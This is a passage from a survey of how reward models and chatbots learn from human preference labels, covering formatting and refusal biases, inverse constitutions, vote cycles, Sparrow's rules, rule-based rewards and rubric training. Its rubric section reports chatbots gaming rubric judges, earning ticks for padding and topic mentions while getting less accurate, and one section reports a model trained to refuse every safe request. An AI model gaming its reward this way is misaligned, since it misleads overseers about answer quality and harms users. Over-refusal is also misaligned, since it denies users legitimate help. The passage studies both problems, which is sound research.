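| Model | Opposed consensus, Anthropic | Opposed consensus, PKU | Different priorities, Anthropic | Different priorities, PKU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
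| Llama-3 8B reward model | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Mistral-7B reward model | 22.9% | 13.1% | 20.5% | 16.1% |
| Llama-3 8B before RLHF | 66.1% | 48.2% | 69.0% | 51.3% |
| Llama-3 8B after RLHF | 67.3% | 50.3% | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| Mistral-7B before RLHF | 8.0% | 58.7% | 39.1% | 42.3% |
| Mistral-7B after RLHF | 9.1% | 60.1% | 43.9% | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% | 52.8% | 16.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% | 35.1% | 25.1% |
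| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |

The two reward models learned priorities close to those in the labels. On Anthropic's data they also opposed the consensus less often than people did. We would expect this if some of the human opposition was noise, because a reward model averages over many similar pairs.

Training the language models with these reward models did not bring their priorities closer to people's. However, the models were trained to write good answers and tested on choosing between two answers by other models. The smaller models may be poor at that task. On Anthropic's data, Llama-3 opposed the consensus more often than chance, and Mistral's rate was about 8% on one dataset and about 60% on the other. The results are therefore weak evidence of which principles the trained models follow when they write.

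### A language model as the judge of principles

GPT-4o almost never opposed the consensus because it had also judged the principles. The test therefore mostly compared GPT-4o with itself. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that even deciding whether an answer "rejects cruelty" takes discretion. If GPT-4o interprets a principle differently from the annotators, an annotator who follows that principle faithfully will seem to break it.

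Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, had six language models apply the same principles to the same pairs of answers. When two models both marked a principle as applicable, they agreed on which answer it favoured only about 72% of the time. A single model agreed with itself 80.5% of the time on repeating the task.

Errors of this size could make a strict rule look like one that annotators sometimes broke. If a model's two readings are equally reliable and err independently, 80.5% agreement means that each is right about 89% of the time. A veto that annotators never broke would then match their labels in only about 89% of the cases it covers. This is another reason not to conclude from Buyl and colleagues' results that nobody applied a veto.

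### Letting a language model propose the principles

A fixed list can only reveal rules that someone thought to put on it. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, generate the list from the labels instead:

1. A language model sees a pair and the annotator's choice, and suggests principles that would explain it.
2. An algorithm groups similar suggestions.
3. It keeps one principle from each group.
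4. The language model applies each remaining principle to all the pairs, and the researchers compare the results with the labels.
5. They keep the principles that do best and drop any that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs.

The result is a short "constitution". To test it, a language model reads the constitution and tries to reproduce labels it has not seen.

In a trial with known rules, such as "prefer cats over dogs", the constitutions often closely matched the rules behind the labels. Accurate predictions of real labels are harder to interpret, because a language model may reproduce the labels from its own sense of a good answer. On AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs each labeled by four people, GPT-4o predicted the labels about as well without a constitution as with one. Findeis and colleagues therefore also reversed all the labels. GPT-4o's agreement with the reversed labels rose from 27%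 without a constitution to 66% with one based on 65 pairs, which shows that the principles contain information about the labels.

They then looked for possible biases in about 13,000 human labels. In votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous chatbots, the answer that better fitted the principle "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" won 57% of the time. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, applied this principle to 97% of pairs. Surely that many pairs don't contain an overly long answer, so it was probably just picking the longer one. Answers with a numbered list won 62% of the time in Chatbot Arena and 72% in PRISM. Answers that put neutrality ahead of information won 58% of the time in PRISM but only 41% in Chatbot Arena.

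Findeis and colleagues also wrote constitutions for two individual Chatbot Arena users with different tastes. Each user's three principles helped a model predict that user's choices but not the other's. But the users had cast only 9 and 12 votes, and the researchers tested the principles on the same votes they had used to find them. If a search tries 100 unrelated principles that each match a vote half the time by luck, the chance that at least one matches eight or more of nine votes is about 86%. Two groups of PRISM participants, with 30 and 80 pairs, also seemed to differ, one favouring concise answers and the other more detailed ones, but there were no separate test data for them either.

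The researchers warn that annotators may not have used the principles the method finds. For example, they doubt that AlpacaEval's annotators deliberately chose wordy answers. They also warn that several different constitutions may fit the same labels equally well.

### Patterns that nobody proposed

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) identify how the answers in each pair differ before they look at the labels. They turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and subtract one answer's list from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a network that describes its input with a few active features, then learns 32 recurring differences per dataset, of which about four are active in a typical pair. A language model names each feature from examples, and the researchers drop names that fail to predict where the feature appears. They then estimate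 how each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred when length stays the same.

The method can only find preferences about features that differ between the answers in a pair. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment, another public dataset, received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to respond. Community Alignment's answers came from one model that was asked for four answers with diverse values, so they differed more in content. If both answers in every pair take the same political line, the dataset can't reveal an annotator's rule about political content, even a strict one.

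The 32 features predicted choices fairly well, scoring 0.672 on average across seven datasets, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A reward model scored 0.766. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, so the features are little help in understanding how annotators treat factual errors.

Some patterns differ sharply between datasets. In Chatbot Arena, headings, lists and bold text raised an answer's win rate by 19 percentage points, while refusing a request lowered it by 31. In Anthropic's data, complying with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowered the win rate by 14 points. A developer who merges the two datasets would combine labels that favor refusals with labels that count against them.

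A recovered principle can match annotators' choices without explaining them. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower, which fits the principle "reject environmentalism". But the annotators probably just wanted relevant answers. The examples suggest that sustainability had nothing to do with the questions, and 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

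Community Alignment also records who gave each label, so Movva and colleagues could estimate how much each feature's effect varied from person to person. The effect of format varied most. Most annotators preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. That estimate comes from a model that assumes people's preferences follow a bell curve. The model would fit the same kind of curve even if a distinct group of people always rejected lists, so it cannot show whether anyone follows such a rule.

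Some annotators had explained their choices in writing. When a language model was used to compare 5,000 explanations with the features active in each pair of answers, 60.4% matched at least one feature, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. This suggests that the features often capture things people noticed. It is weaker evidence of how they decided, since people in Wu's experiment readily explained choices they had not made.

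### The same principles, combined by different rules

Even a perfect list of principles would not reveal the annotators' rule, because it would not say what happens when the principles conflict. Clifford and colleagues tested how much this matters on AlpacaEval, PRISM and Chatbot Arena. They picked up to 30 principles per dataset with Findeis and colleagues' method and combined them in several ways:

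| How the principles decide | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|
| A language model reads the list and chooses | 64.5% |
| Tallying | 60.7% |
| The most accurate principle that applies decides | 60.1% |
| A decision tree fitted to the labels | 58.0% |

The third method, a lexicographic rule, chose a different answer from tallying in about 17% of pairs, but the two were almost equally accurate. Where they differed, the human labels therefore matched tallying only about 52% of the time. The labels provide almost no evidence about which procedure annotators used, if they used either.

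The language model's choices matched the tally only 73% of the time. It could ignore a principle, resolve conflicts differently or use criteria that were not on the list, so its higher accuracy may come partly from its own preferences. After the researchers filtered out poor principles and rewrote vague ones, the language model reached 65.5% accuracy and tallying reached 64.6%, and the two agreed 78% of the time.

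Clifford and colleagues prove that decision trees are biased against tallying when used to discover a rule. With 31 principles, a tree that reproduces a tally exactly needs at least 2¹⁵, or 32,768, endpoints, while a tree for a strict priority order (a lexicographic rule) needs only 63. Researchers usually keep trees small so that people can follow their yes-or-no questions. A small tree may therefore resemble a lexicographic rule even if every annotator was tallying.

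### Cycles in Chatbot Arena votes

Some rules produce cycles in preferences, which can be detected without a list of principles. Xing looked for such cycles in Chatbot Arena votes by testing whether the log-odds sum to zero around every loop. The test discarded ties and kept pairs of chatbots with at least 100 remaining votes, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 chatbots.

Xing split the observed log-odds into a part that scores can reproduce and a cyclic part that they cannot. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the total, measured by squared size and weighted by the number of votes. Chance alone produces some cyclic variation, so Xing fitted a Bradley-Terry model and simulated 2,000 sets of votes from it. The cyclic part averaged 2.5% in the simulations and rarely reached 4.2% (*p* = 0.008). Therefore, no set of chatbot scores makes a Bradley-Terry model fit the votes exactly.

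The misfit is small. The best scores lose 0.0034 bits of information per vote, or roughly 0.0013 after correcting for noise (a fair coin toss carries one bit). The evidence also weakens when ties count as half a win for each side, which raises the *p*-value to 0.06. If the test also includes pairs with fewer votes, the effect is no longer significant.

This result could arise even if no voter has cyclic preferences, because the test compares chatbots rather than individual answers and combines many voters and prompts for each pair. If chatbots rank differently on code, poems and facts, the combined votes can form a cycle even when every user picks the better answer. The adviser's orderly choices of meeting place formed a cycle in much the same way. Xing accepts that pooling can have this effect and treats the result as consistent with uneven attention, not as proof of it.

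Pooling can also hide cycles. If half the voters prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, and the other half have the reverse preferences, every pair splits evenly and the pooled data show no cycle. A cyclic share of 4.2% therefore doesn't limit how many individuals could be choosing by a rule.

### Length and formatting, from votes to chatbots

Surface features are easier to trace because a computer can count words or bold phrases without interpreting a principle. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) found that winning answers in about 50,000 Chatbot Arena votes averaged 192 words and losing ones 160. Lists appeared in 39% of winners and 32% of losers, and bold text in 7.6% of winners and 4.5% of losers. These differences are modest, and part of them may reflect quality, since better chatbots may also format their answers more.

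Reward models appear to have much more extreme formatting preferences. For each formatting pattern, Zhang and colleagues made 200 pairs of answers that were identical except that one had the formatting removed. One Bradley-Terry reward model, FsfairX, preferred the version with bold text in 95.5% of pairs, the version with a list in 68.5%, and the version with emojis in only 15%. Its training data, a mix of several datasets, had bold text in 2.4% of chosen answers and 1.7% of rejected ones, and emojis in 0.5% of chosen answers and 0.6% of rejected ones.

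When two answers are otherwise identical, even a tiny bonus for bold text decides every comparison. The 95.5% therefore shows that FsfairX almost always gives bold text a bonus, but not that the bonus is large enough to outweigh an error. To measure its size, researchers would have to add bold text to the worse answer and see how much worse that answer could be and still win. People did not judge these edited pairs, so nobody knows whether they would also pick the bold version nearly every time. The result therefore doesn't establish that the reward model turned a faint tendency into a strict rule.

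A small bonus can still have a large effect in training, because adding bold text is easier than improving an answer. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on its own answers, ranked by reward models with different formatting biases. Each trained model used more bold text and lists than the original. The bias grew further with training methods that repeatedly generate and score new answers, since the model can keep exploiting whatever the reward model scores highly. One round of this training on 20,000 prompts shifted the model's formatting about as much as a single pass over 60,000 prompts.

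### Whose preference the reward model learned

A reward model's preference may come from the annotators, from earlier training or from a shortcut the model learned on its own. The best way to tell which is to change the labels and retrain the model. Movva and colleagues did this for the preference against refusals in Chatbot Arena. A reward model trained on the original votes picked the safe answer in only 8.9% of safety tests, where guessing would give 25%. After they reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and retrained the model, accuracy rose to 46.2% with no clear loss on other tests. The model's preference against safe refusals therefore came largely from the votes. This doesn't show that the voters followed a rule against refusals, because many of them may have judged each refusal on its merits and found it unhelpful.

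Formatting preferences have a less certain origin. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on UltraFeedback, a dataset labeled by GPT-4, after removing every example with bold text or lists. The model still preferred bold text in 57.5% of the edited pairs, but it preferred lists in only 51%, which is close to chance. The remaining labels could not have taught it anything about bold text directly. The reward model started from a version of Llama-3 that already used a lot of bold text, so the preference may come from that model's earlier training, which could have involved human labels. The effect is also small, and chance alone would produce 57.5% or more in about one of every 50 tests of this size.

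A few biased labels can quickly change a reward model's formatting preferences. Adding pairs equal to 0.7% of the data, in which the bold version always won, raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%. A similar share of pairs favouring lists raised that preference from 51% to 77.5%. If real annotators' labels have the same effect as these artificial ones, a handful of people with a strict formatting rule could noticeably change a reward model, even when most annotators ignore formatting.

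Another way to trace a preference is to compare models of the same kind trained with and without a particular dataset. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) compared two public reward models from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. One was trained on datasets of web answers, summaries and instructions, and the other on those datasets plus Anthropic's. The researchers used GPT-4 Turbo to label whether each answer had each of 19 features, then estimated how many points each feature added to the reward score.

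Harmlessness lowered an answer's score by 0.85 points before the training on Anthropic's data and raised it by 2.09 afterwards, so Anthropic's labels are the likely source of that preference. Eloquence raised the score by 1.40 points before the training and by 0.81 afterwards. The preference for eloquence therefore came before Anthropic's data, although someone who examined only the final model might have attributed it to Anthropic's annotators. It could still reflect the tastes of people who labelled the earlier datasets.

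The final reward model scored the answer people had rejected higher in 26% of Anthropic's pairs, including 8% that the earlier model had ranked as people did. Revel and colleagues think noisy labels are partly responsible. GPT-4 Turbo's judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness agreed with the human label in 86% of the pairs that both reward models ranked as people did, but in only 34% of those that both ranked the other way. But two models might also both disagree with people because they fail to detect the same flaw. For example, an annotator might reject an otherwise good answer for one false date that neither model detects.

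Deleting the suspicious labels works poorly when a feature is common. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues had to discard 57% of their pairs to remove all bold text and lists, and the resulting reward model did worse on tests of chat, safety and reasoning. They got better results by keeping the pairs and training the model to separate quality from formatting, which reduced its preference for bold text from 89% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53%, with little loss on those tests. This method assumes that formatting should not count, so it would remove a sincere preference for readable lists along with any use of formatting as a shortcut for judging quality.

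## Tests of methods that record or model the rule

Correcting a reward model after training requires guessing which of the annotators' preferences were sincere. Developers can avoid some of this guesswork by collecting more than the annotators' choices, or by fitting a model that assumes less about how people choose. Researchers have had mixed results from training annotators to choose the way the algorithm assumes and from fitting a two-stage rule model to their choices. Others have asked annotators about each rule separately, recorded which guideline they applied, replaced the single score, or timed their choices.

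### One question per rule

Glaese, McAleese and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, collected judgments about rules separately from preferences to train Sparrow, a chatbot that could search the web. They wrote 23 short rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice". In one task, a rater saw a single rule, tried to make the chatbot break it and then recorded whether it had. In another, raters picked the best of several replies. The researchers trained a rule model on the first set of labels and a preference model on the second, and used both to train Sparrow. Raters who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations.

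To test whether separate rules help, researchers had raters check 1,078 conversations with an earlier chatbot. Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.53 on whether the chatbot had broken any specific rule and 0.37 on whether it had said anything harmful. The researchers also trained two classifiers on the same labels. The one trained on each rule separately scored 0.85 at detecting a breach of any rule, and the one trained only on the overall verdict scored 0.77 (0.5 is chance). With half the data, the scores were 0.81 and 0.69. The labels were therefore more useful for training classifiers when the dataset recorded which rule the chatbot had broken.

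A list of rules may not cover every harm, though. Of 566 conversations that raters checked for harm in general, at least 19 contained harms that no specific rule covered.

Sparrow also weighed its rules against preference instead of treating them as vetoes. To choose among candidate replies, it multiplied a preference score by the geometric mean of the estimated chances that the reply followed each rule. If all 23 rules enter the formula, a reply with a 1% chance of following one rule and a 100% chance of following the others keeps 82% of its preference score. Raters may even have preferred replies that broke rules, because many of those who picked the best reply had never worked on the rule task.

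### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

OpenAI later moved most of the rule-checking from people to a language model. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) report in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* that some annotators, when ranking replies to users who mentioned self-harm, had favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help users elsewhere. The researchers blame vague instructions, which leave annotators to rely on their own biases.

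Detailed instructions did not solve the problem. Annotators who had worked with OpenAI's safety policies for months rated four replies to each request from 1 to 7. When the chatbot should refuse, a perfect refusal scored 7, a wordy one scored less and prohibited content scored 1. The first chatbot trained on these ratings refused every safe request in the test because of how the examples were chosen. Only a third of the safe requests had an unnecessary refusal among their replies, so refusals appeared in the reward model's training data as good examples three times as often as bad ones. Annotators can therefore apply a guideline faithfully and still produce data that trains a chatbot to depart from it.

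Rule-based rewards don't use the safety comparisons. A language model estimates the probability that simple statements about a reply are true, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language". A small linear model converts these probabilities into points, which the developer adds to the ordinary reward. The researchers fitted the linear model so that a better reply would outscore a worse one by at least one point. The developer therefore largely chooses the size of the gap, as with identity preference optimisation.

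Researchers who knew the policy well compared three chatbots. The annotator data in the second row is a corrected version with more examples of unnecessary refusals.

| Training data | No prohibited content | Answered safe requests | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Plus annotators' safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Plus rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

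The combined score (F1, an average that penalises imbalance) weights both goals equally, so a developer who could not tolerate any prohibited content might still choose the annotators' labels.

The method needed only 518 hand-labelled replies, which the researchers used to refine the language model's instructions. It needs a capable model, since the largest they tried judged about 94% of the statements correctly and the smallest 44%. Mu and colleagues expect the method to be harder to apply to subjective qualities, such as whether an essay is good.

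### Rubrics and the answers that exploit them

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) extended this kind of training to open-ended questions in fields such as medicine and science. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one question. A language model judge checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is usually the weighted share of criteria met. Experts can write the criteria, as physicians did for HealthBench, a test with 5,000 medical conversations.

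Training on rubrics can raise scores considerably. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), it raised the average score on seven benchmarks from 39.2 to 45.6 for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and from 44.0 to 50.4 for a model twice that size.

But a chatbot can earn ticks without answering better. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained small chatbots with either a weak or a strong judge and had three leading models check the ticks. In medicine, the share of newly earned ticks that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. The weak judge often gave credit for meeting half of a criterion or for mentioning the right topic.

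A better judge did not produce better answers overall. When the three leading models compared medical answers using the rubric, they preferred those from the chatbot trained with the strong judge for 85.8% of questions, but without the rubric they preferred the untrained chatbot's answers for 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

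Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the rubrics' content is responsible. About 90% of the weight rewarded answers for containing something, and only about 9% penalised faults such as false claims. It's much easier to list what a good answer should include than every way it could go wrong. They stress that this evidence is only correlational.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes more of the problem to adding up the criteria an answer meets. Its medical tests use two measures. Coverage is the score on the detailed criteria for each question, like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. After ordinary rubric training, the chatbot replied to "My baby has a fever" with about 10,900 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case, one of which is that the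 answer not bury the referral in text.

A test on the untrained model's answers shows why this happens. Adding the name of a relevant item without any analysis raised the reward by 7.3 points on average, and deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. The researchers then kept the wording of the criteria and changed how they combined them:

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
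|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum of ticks | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with answers 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Groups of criteria that count only if all are met | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |

A group that counts only if the answer meets every criterion works much like a veto rule, because meeting the other criteria can't make up for failing one. Perhaps the physicians' criteria recorded what they look for, but the weighted sum replaced how they decide. But strict vetoes were not essential. A version that rewrote the groups and added explicit grounds for failure scored 36.8 on appropriateness. Allowing partial credit within each group made almost no difference (36.3), and an overall score did about as well.

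None of these rewards brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's level. The rewards still sum the groups' points, so a chatbot can still gain by adding material. A language model, not clinicians, scored both measures. Under a weighted sum, appropriateness fell in science and general dialogue too, but it rose by 16 points in writing, which the researchers could not explain.

Others try to make the list of criteria harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at every training step, *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training starts, and *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria in response to the chatbot's errors.

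### Recording the guideline behind each label

Rubrics and rule-based rewards fix the rules in advance. A developer who relies on annotators can instead ask them which guideline they applied. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 200 sentences from news articles. Two annotators labelled each sentence subjective or objective, using 12 guidelines. Two others, who did not know which labels the researchers wanted, picked the guidelines that fitted each sentence, and the researchers converted these picks into labels.

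Agreement on the labels, again measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.54 and 0.62 in two batches for the first pair of annotators and 0.46 and 0.58 for the second. Agreement on the guidelines was much lower, at 0.29 and 0.39. The second pair picked different guidelines in 115 cases, and in 66 of those their picks still led to the same label. An ordinary dataset would have recorded these 66 cases only as agreement. It also would not have shown how the first pair worked. They said they often relied on their own criteria and consulted the guidelines mainly for difficult sentences.

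Annotators took about 150 minutes per 100 sentences to pick guidelines, compared with 60 minutes to assign ordinary labels. But if a developer later changes which guidelines count towards which label, they can convert the old picks to new labels without having the data annotated again.

A model trained on such data may still learn to predict the label without learning the rule. Ruggeri and colleagues trained a model on social-media comments whose labels included the type of sexism. It flagged 788 of the 970 sexist comments in the test but gave the wrong type for 423 of them.

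The method would be harder to use for comparisons. Ruggeri and colleagues hid the final labels so that annotators could not choose a label first and then look for a guideline to justify it. But an annotator who compares two answers and picks "any factual error loses" will almost certainly know which answer loses. The form would also need an option such as "no guideline decided this". Otherwise, annotators who followed a personal rule would have to name a guideline they had not used.

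### Reasons that people can correct

A language model can also suggest reasons for a choice and let the person correct them. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) had a model write reasons for choosing either option in many pairs, then condense them into ten dimensions, such as privacy for moral dilemmas or emotional depth for films. In two experiments, 450 people judged dilemmas and 449 chose films, and each person made 20 choices. After each choice, some participants saw three statements of what it implied about their preferences. One group could keep or remove each statement. Another could change its strength, which for films ranged from "skip" to "love".

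The table shows how much each step improved predictions of a person's other choices, in percentage points. The last two rows are gains on top of the first.

| Step | Dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Using the ten dimensions instead of ten random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Letting people remove statements | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Letting people change their strength | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The −0.7 is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. Corrections helped most when the system had seen only a few of a person's choices.

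People who removed statements about films clearly preferred the resulting summary of their tastes to one based only on their choices, even though the preferred summary predicted their choices no better. People's approval of an explanation is therefore poor evidence that it is right.

The method can stop a model from attributing a choice to an irrelevant feature, but it doesn't record rules. Participants could edit the suggested statements but could not add reasons. The fitted model is still a Bradley-Terry model whose score is a weighted sum, so someone who rejects every answer with an error could say only that they care a great deal about accuracy. Wojtowicz and colleagues also derived 15 dimensions for chatbot answers but did not test them on people. Those dimensions captured about 6% of the variation between answers, while the dimensions for dilemmas and films captured about 15%.

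### Replacing the single score

A developer can also keep the ordinary labels and change the formula that connects them to scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues, who proved the Borda result, propose learning a distribution of scores for each answer. If every distribution is a bell curve, then

P(A chosen over B) = Φ((mean of A − mean of B) / √(spread of A² + spread of B²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and the spread is the standard deviation.

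This helps when annotators follow different rules. In the two-rule dataset, 60% of annotators rank the answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, and Bradley-Terry wrongly puts B ahead of A. Suppose the new model gives A a mean of 0.30 and a spread of 1, and gives B and C means of 0.05 and 0, each with a spread of 0.01. It then predicts that A beats B 60% of the time and C 62% of the time, and that B almost always beats C, which is very close to the data. A has the highest mean, but the developer can see from its wide spread that people disagree about it. A cautious developer could compare the answers by their tenth percentiles, which are −0.98 for A and 0.04 for B, and choose B.

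The spread doesn't reveal which rule each group used. Nor can this model handle the threshold rule's cycle, because the answer with the higher mean must win more than half the time. (Distributions of other shapes allow mild cycles. But if the three scores are independent, the three wins in a cycle cannot all have probabilities above about 62%.)

A general preference model can represent strong cycles because it predicts the winner from both answers at once and does not score them separately. In a simple version, each answer has two numbers, x and y, and the log-odds that A beats B are

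x(A) × y(B) − y(A) × x(B)

The annotator with the threshold rule prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, with one slip in 100. If A is at (2.3, 0), B at (−1.15, 2) and C at (−1.15, −2), the log-odds are 4.6 for each of the three wins, which matches that slip rate.

The developer then needs a new training goal, since no answer has the highest score. Xing mentions methods from game theory, which search for a mixture of answers that no alternative beats more than half the time. For the cycle, the best mixture gives each answer a third of the time. In the two-rule dataset, the best mixture always gives A, which corrects the Borda ranking but ignores the 40% of annotators who rank A last.

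Reproducing the cycle may be a mistake if the annotator ignored small differences in accuracy only to save effort, because the chatbot will then give the least accurate answer a third of the time. General preference models also have more to learn, because they compare pairs of answers instead of scoring each answer, and 100 answers have 100 scores but form 4,950 pairs.

Neither replacement recovers how much an error matters, because if annotators reject a wrong date as often as a dangerous dose, the two errors still produce the same win rates.

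### How long a choice takes

Response times might supply some of the missing information about the size of the gap. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew the exact gap between the options, which ranged from zero to three steps.

Each choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the gap. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the gap. On average, people took 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds at the largest gap.

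Response time is still a weak clue. At 0.035 bits per choice, a developer would need at least 29 timings to get one bit of information about the size of a gap. People also differed in how reliably they chose. With a gap of one step, the fitted curves imply that the least sensitive person picked the closer bar about 61% of the time and the most sensitive about 94%. A developer who pooled their choices would confuse differences between people with differences between pairs.

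The participants judged angles rather than expressing preferences, and their task had one relevant feature and a correct answer. Chatbot answers take time to read, so a slow choice might only mean that the answers were long. Rules can also make response times misleading. An annotator who rejects any answer with an error may decide within seconds of spotting a wrong date in the first line, and the speed would suggest a large gap in value. If the error is a dangerous dose near the end, the annotator might take minutes to find it, and the delay would suggest a small gap. Xing notes that annotation platforms typically record response times already, so they are easy to collect.

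### The Great Fire answers, recorded three ways

In the Great Fire example, answer A is fuller but gets the date wrong by a day. Suppose an annotator follows the rule "any factual error loses", notices the wrong date early and picks B after 15 seconds. An ordinary dataset would store only "B". Three of the other methods would store more:

| Method | Record |
|---|---|
| Rubric with three criteria | A: correct date no, causes yes, effects on the city yes. B: yes, yes, no |
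| Guideline record | B, because "any factual error loses" |
| Response time | B, after 15 seconds |

With equal weights, each answer scores two out of three on the rubric, so the annotator's firm choice of B becomes a tie. The guideline record explains the choice but omits that A's date was wrong by only one day and that A was otherwise fuller. The short response time might suggest that B is far better, but someone who weighed everything would narrowly prefer A.

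The developer might later decide that an error of one day should not settle a comparison. With the guideline record, the developer could find every pair that this rule had decided, and annotators could look at those pairs again. With the rubric, the developer could reduce the weight on the date and put A ahead without any new labels. The response time would not help the developer find the pairs or correct the ranking.
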